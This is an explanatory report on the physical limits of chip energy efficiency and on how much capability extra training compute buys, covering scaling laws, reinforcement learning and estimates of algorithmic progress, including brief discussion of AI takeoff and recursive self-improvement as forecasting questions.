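A transistor is an electrical switch. A thin channel of silicon connects two of its terminals, and a third terminal, the gate, sits beside the channel behind an insulating layer. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel, which lets current flow between the other two terminals. Without that voltage, the channel blocks nearly all current.

Almost all of today's chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, which pairs two kinds of transistor. One conducts when the gate voltage is high and the other when it is low, so one of each pair is always off and little current flows while the circuit holds still. The circuit uses most of its energy when it changes state, because it must charge or discharge the gates and wires connected to it:

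energy per charge and discharge = capacitance × voltage²

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire or gate takes up per volt.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. If everything falls to 0.7 of its former value, the results are:

- Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip.
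- Capacitance falls to 0.7 and voltage squared to about 0.5, so each switch uses about a third of the energy.
- Signals take 0.7 times as long, so the chip can run 1.4 times as fast.

The chip then does 2.8 times as much work with the same power, and it gets no hotter. Chipmakers followed this rule, called Dennard scaling, for about three decades.

Dennard scaling ended because voltage could not keep falling. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current. At room temperature, lowering the gate voltage by 60 millivolts cuts this leakage at most tenfold, so a transistor that switches on at a voltage 120 millivolts lower can leak up to a hundred times as much when it is off. By the mid-2000s, leakage was wasting so much power that chipmakers nearly stopped lowering the voltage, which was then around 1 volt and is about 0.7 volts today.

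With the voltage stuck, faster switching meant more heat, so clock speeds stopped rising too. Intel sold a 3.8 GHz processor in 2004. The H100 runs at 1.83 GHz and Rubin at 2.38 GHz, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once, which suits neural networks well because their arithmetic is easy to split up. But energy efficiency improved more slowly than before. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling of operations per joule every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years since.

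### What Moore's law still delivers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It doesn't cover speed or energy use, so it was able to continue after Dennard scaling ended. TSMC's latest processes and plans show how much the doubling has slowed.

| Process | Production | Compared with | Speed at equal power | Or power at equal speed | Density |
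|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | late 2025 | 3-nanometre process | +15% | −30% | over 1.15× |
| A16 | 2027 | N2P, an improved N2 | +8–10% | −15–20% | 1.07–1.10× |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | +3–4% | −8–10% | 1.02–1.03× |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | up to +15% | up to −30% | about 1.2× |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | small gain | small gain | about 1.06× |

From TSMC's N2 process to its A14, density rises by about a fifth in roughly three years. At that pace, density would take 11 years to double. The same step cuts power by 30%, which allows 1.43 times as much work per joule, a gain of about 13% a year. *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware) reports that A16 has slipped by a year. The main improvement in A13, which TSMC (2026) presented in April, is a 6% reduction in area.

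Chip features have shrunk more slowly than the names of manufacturing processes suggest. On a 3-nanometre process, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart, and the 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects 38 nanometres in 2037. In June 2026 IBM announced a process it calls 0.7-nanometre, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack*. A length of 0.7 nanometres is about the width of three silicon atoms, and no part of a working transistor's wiring is nearly that small.

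SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, has shrunk even less. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the SRAM cell, which holds one bit, took up 0.021 square micrometres in TSMC's main 3-nanometre process, the same as in the 5-nanometre process before it. Accounts of the next process, N2, conflict. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, written before TSMC presented its paper, gives about 0.0175 square micrometres. LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* and IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) give 0.021, based on the presentation, and are probably right. All three agree that N2 stores about 38 megabits per square millimetre, more than its predecessor. If the cell did not shrink, the gain came from giving less area to the circuits around the cells, which TSMC can't do many more times. Chips that keep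 a whole network in SRAM, such as those of Groq and Cerebras, therefore have little to gain from newer processes.

There is less evidence on cost per transistor, because TSMC does not publish its prices. Press reports have put an N2 wafer at about $30,000 and a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000. If these reports are right, an N2 wafer costs about 50% more but holds only about 15% more transistors, which makes each transistor about 30% more expensive. For most of the history of Moore's law, each new process made transistors cheaper. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) also report rising costs in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, a review of a leading industry conference, and write that improvements in scaling and power have "slowed to a crawl".

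AI chips improved faster than the manufacturing processes they were built on. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the H100 at 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule and Meta's MTIA chip at 2.1 × 10^12. Rubin, which comes four years after the H100, performs 1.7 to 2.2 × 10^12, depending on its power setting. That is 1.2 to 1.6 times the H100's efficiency, whereas growth of 40% a year would have given 3.8 times. At 8 bits, which Nvidia has focused on more, Rubin is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient as the H100, closer to the trend but still below it.

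### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit that may be 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it leaves only one, whatever the bit was before. The memory has become more orderly, so by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must become less orderly, and they do so by absorbing heat. The minimum is:

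energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, 240 million times as much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) warns that this ratio does not directly measure the room for improvement, because one arithmetic operation involves many bit changes.

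The H100's published figures are 80 billion transistors, 1.83 billion clock ticks a second and about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If every transistor switched at each tick, there would be 148,000 switches per operation. In a typical chip only about a tenth do, which gives about 15,000. The H100 uses about 240 million times Landauer's minimum energy per operation, so each switch uses about 16,000 times the minimum.

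Designers can reduce the number of switches per operation, but they can't get it down to one. Ho and colleagues estimate that a bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors. A 16-bit multiplier has 16 times the circuitry, so it needs about 4,800. The H100 uses at least ten times that many per operation, because it also has circuits to fetch data, issue instructions and handle other number formats. More specialised chips can leave out some of these circuits.

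The energy of each switch can't fall to Landauer's minimum either, because random thermal motion would flip the bits. In a simple model, noise flips a switch of energy E with probability e^(−E/kT). An H100 has about 1.5 × 10^20 chances of an error every second, counting every transistor at every clock cycle. If E were 50 kT, the chip would make an error about every 30 seconds. At 70 kT it would make one about every five hundred years, which is reliable enough, but 70 kT is about 100 times Landauer's minimum.

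The wires use even more energy. On-chip wiring has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, a figure that has barely changed in 15 years. Neighbouring transistors on an H100 are around 100 nanometres apart. Charging and discharging a wire of that length at 0.7 volts takes about 10^-17 joules, 3,400 times Landauer's minimum, and many wires are far longer. Ho and colleagues list about 6 × 10^-13 joules for sending one bit across a chip and 5 × 10^-12 joules for reading one from ordinary memory. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes over a hundred times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it.

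*Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts AI hardware 10^19 to 10^20 times above the thermodynamic limit, a far bigger gap than 240 million. The figure is so large because it also includes the roughly 10^12 operations a language model performs to write each token, and that number depends on software as well as hardware.

### An estimate of the limit for CMOS

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a CMOS chip could become if engineers designed it for efficiency above all else. Their model adds the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

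energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They left out leakage, because newer transistor shapes have cut it by orders of magnitude, and chose a range for every other quantity.

| Quantity | Range in the model | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 | Landauer's minimum plus a margin for reliability |
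| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | a bare multiplier, up to one with heavy overhead |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | at least one per switch |
| Capacitance (picofarads per cm) | 0.2 to 2 | a tenfold improvement, down to none |
| Wire length per switch (nanometres) | 12.5 to 190 | the smallest plausible transistors, up to the 2037 roadmap |
| Voltage (volts) | 0.1 to 0.6 | the lowest practical level, up to the roadmap |

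If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, which together allows roughly 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from all the ranges many times. The geometric mean of their results is 4.7 × 10^15, about half as much, because in most draws either the transistors or the wires use far more energy than the other and account for most of the total. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

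Dividing the 4-bit figure by 16 gives 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. The researchers interpret this as a 50% chance that CMOS efficiency will stop improving before it reaches that level.

By the same calculation, Rubin's energy efficiency could still improve by a factor of 130 to 170 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, where Rubin does 1.5 to 1.9 × 10^13 operations per joule, the factor is 240 to 310. It is larger at 4 bits because Rubin runs only about nine times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, while under the model's assumptions a 4-bit operation could take a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one.

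The estimate is probably optimistic for real workloads because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, while AI chips spend much of their energy moving data to and from memory. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the CMOS floor much higher, at around 10^-13 joules per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues among its sources, but their central estimate is about 3 × 10^-15 joules even for a 16-bit operation, and Rubin's 4-bit operations already take only 5 to 7 × 10^-14 joules. The 10^-13 figure is closer to the energy use of chips from a few years ago than to a limit.

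If efficiency kept rising 40% a year, CMOS would use up its remaining room for improvement, a factor of 130 to 310, in 15 to 17 years. At the 13% a year that TSMC's processes alone provide, this would take over 40 years. A gain of 40% a year comes to about 9% in three months, so a developer could not use the remaining room suddenly, however large it is.

### A forecast of when GPUs would stop improving

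In *Predicting GPU Performance*, published by Epoch AI in 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the limit from transistor size rather than energy. They used data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. Two features explained nearly all the differences in speed: transistor size, for which they used the name of the manufacturing process as a proxy, and the number of cores, the small processors that work in parallel on a GPU. They extended both trends until transistors reached a minimum size, at or above 0.7 nanometres, and cores reached a minimum number of transistors. On this forecast, GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations a second.

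According to NVIDIA, Rubin performs 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second at 32-bit precision, so it reached the predicted final range in 2026. But the H100 already performed 0.67 × 10^14 with one large piece of silicon, and Rubin has two, so 32-bit speed per piece has not risen since 2022.

This does not mean that GPUs have reached their limits early, because the forecast left out tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Nvidia has used the new transistors mainly for those. Rubin is about 30 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 270 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic. The model could not capture this shift because it measured progress in 32-bit arithmetic, which AI developers were abandoning. Its measure of size is also out of date. A process called 0.7-nanometre now exists, at least in IBM's laboratory, but it is not the limit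 of miniaturisation that the model described. The forecast was right that shrinking transistors would soon contribute much less, but it did not account for stacking chips on top of each other, which the industry turned to next.

### The brain as a yardstick

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, used physical limits to argue against a sudden takeoff. His essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that the human brain is about as efficient as a physical learning machine can be. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, from a contest for people who checked the essay, calls this a radical claim that the brain could not improve its speed, energy use or memory bandwidth without getting worse on one of the others.

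If Cannell is right, engineers will have made most of the possible hardware improvements by the time their machines match the brain. An AI that then tried to design better chips would find little left to improve, so it couldn't quickly multiply its own intelligence that way.

The argument was partly a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain was about a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell objected that a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, does an analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a bit, and that moving signals uses most of the energy. Both points also apply to chips.

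*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the physics, including the factor of roughly fifty that Cannell adds to the energy needed to erase bits reliably. Cannell answered that Landauer had analysed errors in erasing bits, as had several later papers. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier around it, but thermodynamics doesn't require a machine to lose all that energy as heat each time. Cannell's factor is therefore not a physical limit, but it is reasonable for chips like today's, because ordinary CMOS circuits do lose that energy.

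Estimates of the brain's computing power are too uncertain to settle how it compares with silicon. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith collected estimates that mostly fell between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so this range works out to 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. At the bottom of the range, Rubin is already about 30 times as efficient as the brain. In the middle, the brain is about three times as efficient as Rubin, and CMOS could eventually be nearly 100 times as efficient as the brain. The brain matches the limit for CMOS, as Cannell's argument needs, only at the top of the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* leans towards the upper half because it rates the brain's cortex as still better at recognising patterns than hundreds or thousands of watts of AI hardware.

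Other critics accepted the physics for the sake of argument but rejected the conclusion. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that a fast takeoff needs hardware better than the brain, since it could begin when someone finds algorithms as capable as the brain's that run on whatever chips exist at the time. Others pointed out that the brain has to fit inside a skull, stay cool and live on food, and that a data centre has none of these constraints. A chip can therefore be worth running even if it uses a hundred times the brain's power.

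Cannell's own arithmetic implies that many human-level AIs could run even if chips became no more efficient. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he supposed that one human-level AI would need 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power. All the world's energy would then support about 250 million of them, but chip production was the tighter limit, at a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year. Production has since grown enormously. AI data centres had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which would be enough for 1.5 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. The efficiency argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could redesign its chips to be a million times better, but a poor reason to expect a slow transition if existing chips can already run millions of copies.

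### Ways round the limits

Three-dimensional stacking is the most mature alternative. AMD has sold accelerators with stacked processor chips since 2023, and Nvidia plans to stack them in Feynman, the generation after Rubin, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). TSMC expects to stack chips made on its A14 process in 2029. Stacking saves energy by shortening the wires between circuits, but each transistor still uses as much energy as before when it switches. Two layers also produce nearly twice the heat from the same area, so cooling soon limits how many layers can work at full speed. A simpler way to enlarge a processor is to place more chips side by side. TSMC plans packages with about ten large processor chips in 2028, compared with two in Rubin. Such a package would do the work of several accelerators and use about as much power as they do.

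Engineers are also working on the transistors and wires themselves. Wong and colleagues describe transistors stacked in pairs and wires made of ruthenium instead of copper. In one of Samsung's tests, ruthenium wires with carefully aligned crystals had 46% lower resistance. Sheets of material a few atoms thick could replace silicon in the transistor's channel and leak much less current. But growing good sheets can require temperatures above 800 °C, and one of the two transistor types that CMOS needs still performs badly when made from them, so mass production is probably at least a decade away.

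The optical links between servers are moving closer to the processor. TSMC planned to start producing links built into the chip package in 2026, and it says they use half as much power as plug-in modules. Computing with light is much less advanced. Optical circuits can multiply numbers with very little energy, but converting data from electricity to light and back uses much of the energy saved, and light is hard to store.

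Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and switch with very little energy, but they work only a few degrees above absolute zero. Landauer's minimum is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300, but cooling cancels this advantage because even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4 kelvin. Real ones need several hundred. Even with cooling, superconducting chips could still use much less energy than CMOS, because CMOS is so far above the minimum. The technology is at an early stage. A processor that researchers at Yokohama National University described in 2020 worked on 4-bit numbers and had about 20,000 switching elements, compared with the H100's 80 billion transistors.

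Reversible computing is meant to avoid Landauer's bound altogether. A reversible circuit never erases a bit, so its inputs can always be worked out from its outputs, and it returns most of the charge on its wires to the power supply instead of turning it into heat. But the charge has to move gradually, and halving the loss makes the circuit take about twice as long. The chip's owner then needs more chips for the same job, which isn't worthwhile while chips cost far more than electricity. Ho and colleagues call the approach very challenging in digital CMOS and leave it out of their estimate. The start-up Vaire Computing had its first test chip made in 2025, but nobody sells a reversible processor.

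Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory beside the arithmetic and sending signals only when something changes. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) notes that those built from digital CMOS cannot beat the limits of CMOS devices. It argues for new devices and cites a US Department of Energy roadmap that aims for a hundredfold gain in efficiency within ten years and a thousandfold gain within twenty. The first target would require efficiency to grow by 58% a year, well above the 40% trend. The second exceeds the central estimate of what CMOS can achieve, so it would probably require one of these alternatives to work outside the laboratory.

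### More chips instead of better ones

Physical limits cap how much computing a chip of a given size can do, and how much it can do per joule, but not how many chips people can build. Most of the recent growth in AI computing power has come from using more chips and more electricity. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months (about 2.3-fold growth a year) since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, while efficiency has improved by about 40% a year.

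Even if chips stopped improving, companies could keep adding more of them. Ten times the AI capacity of late 2025 would draw about 300 GW, less than a tenth of the world's electricity. Building that much would be a vast project, but it is physically possible.

Electricity would eventually limit how cheap computing could get, though. Ho and colleagues compare an H100's price of about $30,000 in 2023 with the roughly $3,000 of electricity it uses in five years. Even if the chip were free, the electricity would still cost $3,000, so cheaper manufacturing alone could make computing at most 11 times cheaper.

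## How much capability extra training compute buys

Training a model with more computing power makes it better, but each gain takes many times more compute than the last. If software stays the same, nine times the compute improves a model about as much as eight months of recent progress, and thirty times the compute about as much as thirteen months. Both figures depend heavily on how fast software has been improving, which is hard to measure.

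### How loss falls with compute

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. A model that always assigned that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model can do this because text is never fully predictable.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 networks of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

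L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of connections in the network, usually called parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a finite network.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from having a finite amount of text.

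The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. More compute cannot lower E, so it can shrink only the last two terms, which make up the reducible loss.

Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget a larger network leaves less compute for text. The best split is the one where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps. Setting the derivative to zero gives

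a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. For that to hold, N must grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)), and then both terms shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b)) = C^(−0.154)

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

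In the earlier example, a data centre trained a network of 500 billion connections on 10 trillion tokens, then used ten times the compute to train a network 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as many tokens. With the published values, the loss falls from 1.83 to 1.79, and the typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from 16.1% to 16.7%. Many tokens are either easy or impossible to guess, so much of this small average gain probably comes from tokens that require knowledge or reasoning.

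### What later work has revised

Hoffmann's formula corrected an older one. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to train a larger network. OpenAI accordingly trained GPT-3 on only 1.7 tokens of text per connection. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20, and their model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion connections and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat much larger networks. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) attributes the disagreement partly to a warm-up phase at the start of training that was too long for the small models in the 2020 experiments.

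The exact exponents are less certain than the general shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data and found that the published formula did not fit it well. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text and got 0.353 for both exponents. The change makes little difference to the returns on compute:

| More compute | Reducible loss removed, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 | Reducible loss removed, both 0.353 |
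|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 16% | 18% |
| 10-fold | 30% | 33% |
| 31-fold | 41% | 45% |
| 100-fold | 51% | 56% |

The advice on how much text to use has held up too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that errors of up to 15% in the reported model sizes barely change the ratio of 20 tokens per connection. But that ratio minimises only the cost of training. Developers now often train a smaller network on far more text because smaller networks are cheaper to run, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

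### Why lower loss is not the same as more capability

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's December 2026 article compared the loss of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The values below come from a Chinese news account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

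| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so Claude and GPT losses cannot be compared. The index scores are not perfectly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available form.

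The three Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, yet the last scores about 10 points higher than the first. OpenAI's o3 beats GPT-4o by 22 points with almost no difference in loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capability but no ceiling. Reinforcement learning can raise a model far above that floor.

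Loss still matters, since it fell by a tenth from Fable 5 to the November model and the score rose by 16 points. But the fall did not necessarily come from more compute. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier with training runs under 10^26 FLOP even if nothing restricted its research. If so, a company with a million spare chips has less of an advantage than you would predict from the scaling law alone.

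OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Nobody outside OpenAI knows the irreducible loss of the text the company uses for this measurement, so outsiders cannot calculate from these figures how much extra compute the drop would have taken.

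In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the drop was partly the release of a training overhang. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in about March 2026 with the model code-named Spud. It then applied two years of accumulated research and quickly trained several larger models on compute it already had. The timing fits, but gw presents this as a default explanation to beat, not an established fact. Even if it is right, OpenAI had to improve its software before it could use the spare compute this way, and 机器之心 reports that improvement in OpenAI's index scores sped up much less than improvement in its loss.

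### Models that relied on compute

The cleanest way to test the effect of extra compute would be to train the same model twice with different amounts of it. Leading developers have not published such a test at full size, but a few models allow a similar comparison.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It had much more pretraining compute than its predecessors but none of the reinforcement learning on long reasoning that had produced o1. OpenAI did not disclose how much pretraining compute it used. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company who had early access to the model, said that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute, which would give GPT-4.5 about ten times as much as GPT-4.

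*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) helps put the result in context by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on this measure. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gain of 0.49. By the paper's estimate of the returns to compute, explained below, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39. That leaves only 0.10 for two years of better software, which the paper estimates added about 0.3 units a year to the best models. Either the extra compute added less than expected, or most of the software gains of those years came from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked. The second explanation is more likely, since o1 reached 2.28 with about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o.

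xAI, the company that is now SpaceXAI, also relied on compute. Outside estimates put its Grok 3 and Grok 4 at roughly 3 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP each, more than nearly all other models of 2025. Grok 4 reached 2.51 units in July of that year, exactly level with o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 2.22 on a smaller budget. According to a company statement that Willison (2025) relayed, its training took less than 10^26 FLOP and cost some tens of millions of dollars. A young company was thus able to use compute to catch up with the leaders, but several times the compute did not put it far ahead of them. Neither comparison isolates compute, because the companies' data and methods differed too.

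### Compute in reinforcement learning

Much less is known about the returns to compute in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 showed accuracy on a mathematics contest rising by similar steps each time the company multiplied the compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI then used about ten times as much for o3. The score rose from 2.28 to 2.51 units, equal to five months of progress at the trend of 0.55 units a year, though other improvements probably contributed. Tenfold increases added little to total training compute then because reinforcement learning was still a small part of it. xAI said Grok 4 already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so another tenfold increase would have required an enormous training run.

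In 2025 Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how results improve during reinforcement learning. Results followed an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then gradually levelling off near a ceiling. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it sooner. If the software stays the same, extra compute therefore helps until the model has learned most of what it can from its set of tasks. After that the developer needs new tasks or a better method. Anthropic already trains on thousands of task environments, which suggests how much preparation a sudden large increase would need.

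Reinforcement learning changed the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Both effects appeared in three measures weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, which gave models unusual machine-learning problems to solve in few attempts and without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

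Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 for the industry as a whole. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that only OpenAI sped up then, and that Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in late 2025, when it adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale. Both companies first had to work out the method, so these accelerations are better evidence about software than about what idle chips could do.

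### Separating compute from software

Developers usually add compute and improve their methods at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Ho and colleagues separate them with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation included four models of different sizes trained in nearly the same way, so differences in capability within a generation should come mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units.

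Once the researchers knew k (0.168), they could calculate b for every other model. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer would need about 6 times as much compute, or e^(0.297/0.168), to get the same gain without better software, so software efficiency was growing about sixfold a year.

The sixfold estimate is very rough, with a range from 1 to 50. The estimate is 5 for Llama and 4 for Llama 2, but 20 for Llama 3.1, because its larger models gained less from their extra compute. The researchers could not explain the difference. Their central estimate is ninefold if they follow the models with the most efficient software instead of the most capable ones.

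Older estimates are lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used pretraining results up to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew nearly threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated growth of about 3.5-fold a year.

The highest estimates, 16- to 60-fold a year, come from tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. They measure how fast developers can catch up with the frontier, which is easier than advancing it because a small model can learn from the output of a larger one. Critics suspected that a few inefficient models, especially Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, had made the starting points too high. Removing those two lowers the upper figure from 57 to 44 and leaves the lower one at 16, so they explain only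 a small part of the high estimates.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that even the moderate estimates may be too high. Apart from the transformer, it says, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Much of the rest came from better training data and from fitting programs to particular chips. Some estimates may count gains from fitting programs to chips twice. For example, if a company buys more chips and utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, engineers may restore it to 60% and record a 1.5-fold gain in software, although the additional chips already account for the whole increase in computing power.

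One check in the essay is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on one set of tests for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving over seven years combines factors of six from cheaper hardware, five from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and eight from better data. These factors are guesses, but they illustrate how much of the progress credited to "software" can come from better training text.

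### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

All these estimates treat compute and software as separate factors, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the two depend on each other. An earlier study had estimated that software became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks with and without the period's main innovations and could account for less than a tenfold gain. The innovations also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects.

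The researchers found most of the missing gain only when they compared networks of several sizes. The transformer replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023 gives a several-hundredfold gain from the switch to transformers. Switching from the 2020 scaling advice to Hoffmann's adds another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct. Their largest network had only 29 million connections, so the extrapolation covers many orders of magnitude.

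If this is right, some of the progress that statisticians credit to new software really came from giving more compute to old software. Hardware would then be worth more than the sixfold estimate implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case:

capability = the smaller of (algorithm quality, training compute) × training compute

When algorithm quality is far ahead of compute, ten times the compute raises capability a hundredfold, because the developer also benefits from methods that did nothing at the smaller scale. A company that suddenly obtained many more chips could gain from both the extra compute and these methods, without inventing anything new. But the paper also offers another explanation for Gundlach's result, which is that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because their compute was growing. Developers can hardly test a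 method at a scale they have never reached, so they seem unlikely to have a large stock of proven but unused methods.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is small in practice. He asks the reverse question, whether software could keep improving quickly if compute stood still. Gundlach's result seems to imply that it couldn't, but that result compares algorithms across a decade in which compute grew enormously. Companies probably measure their progress every few months or every year, and compute grows much less in that time.

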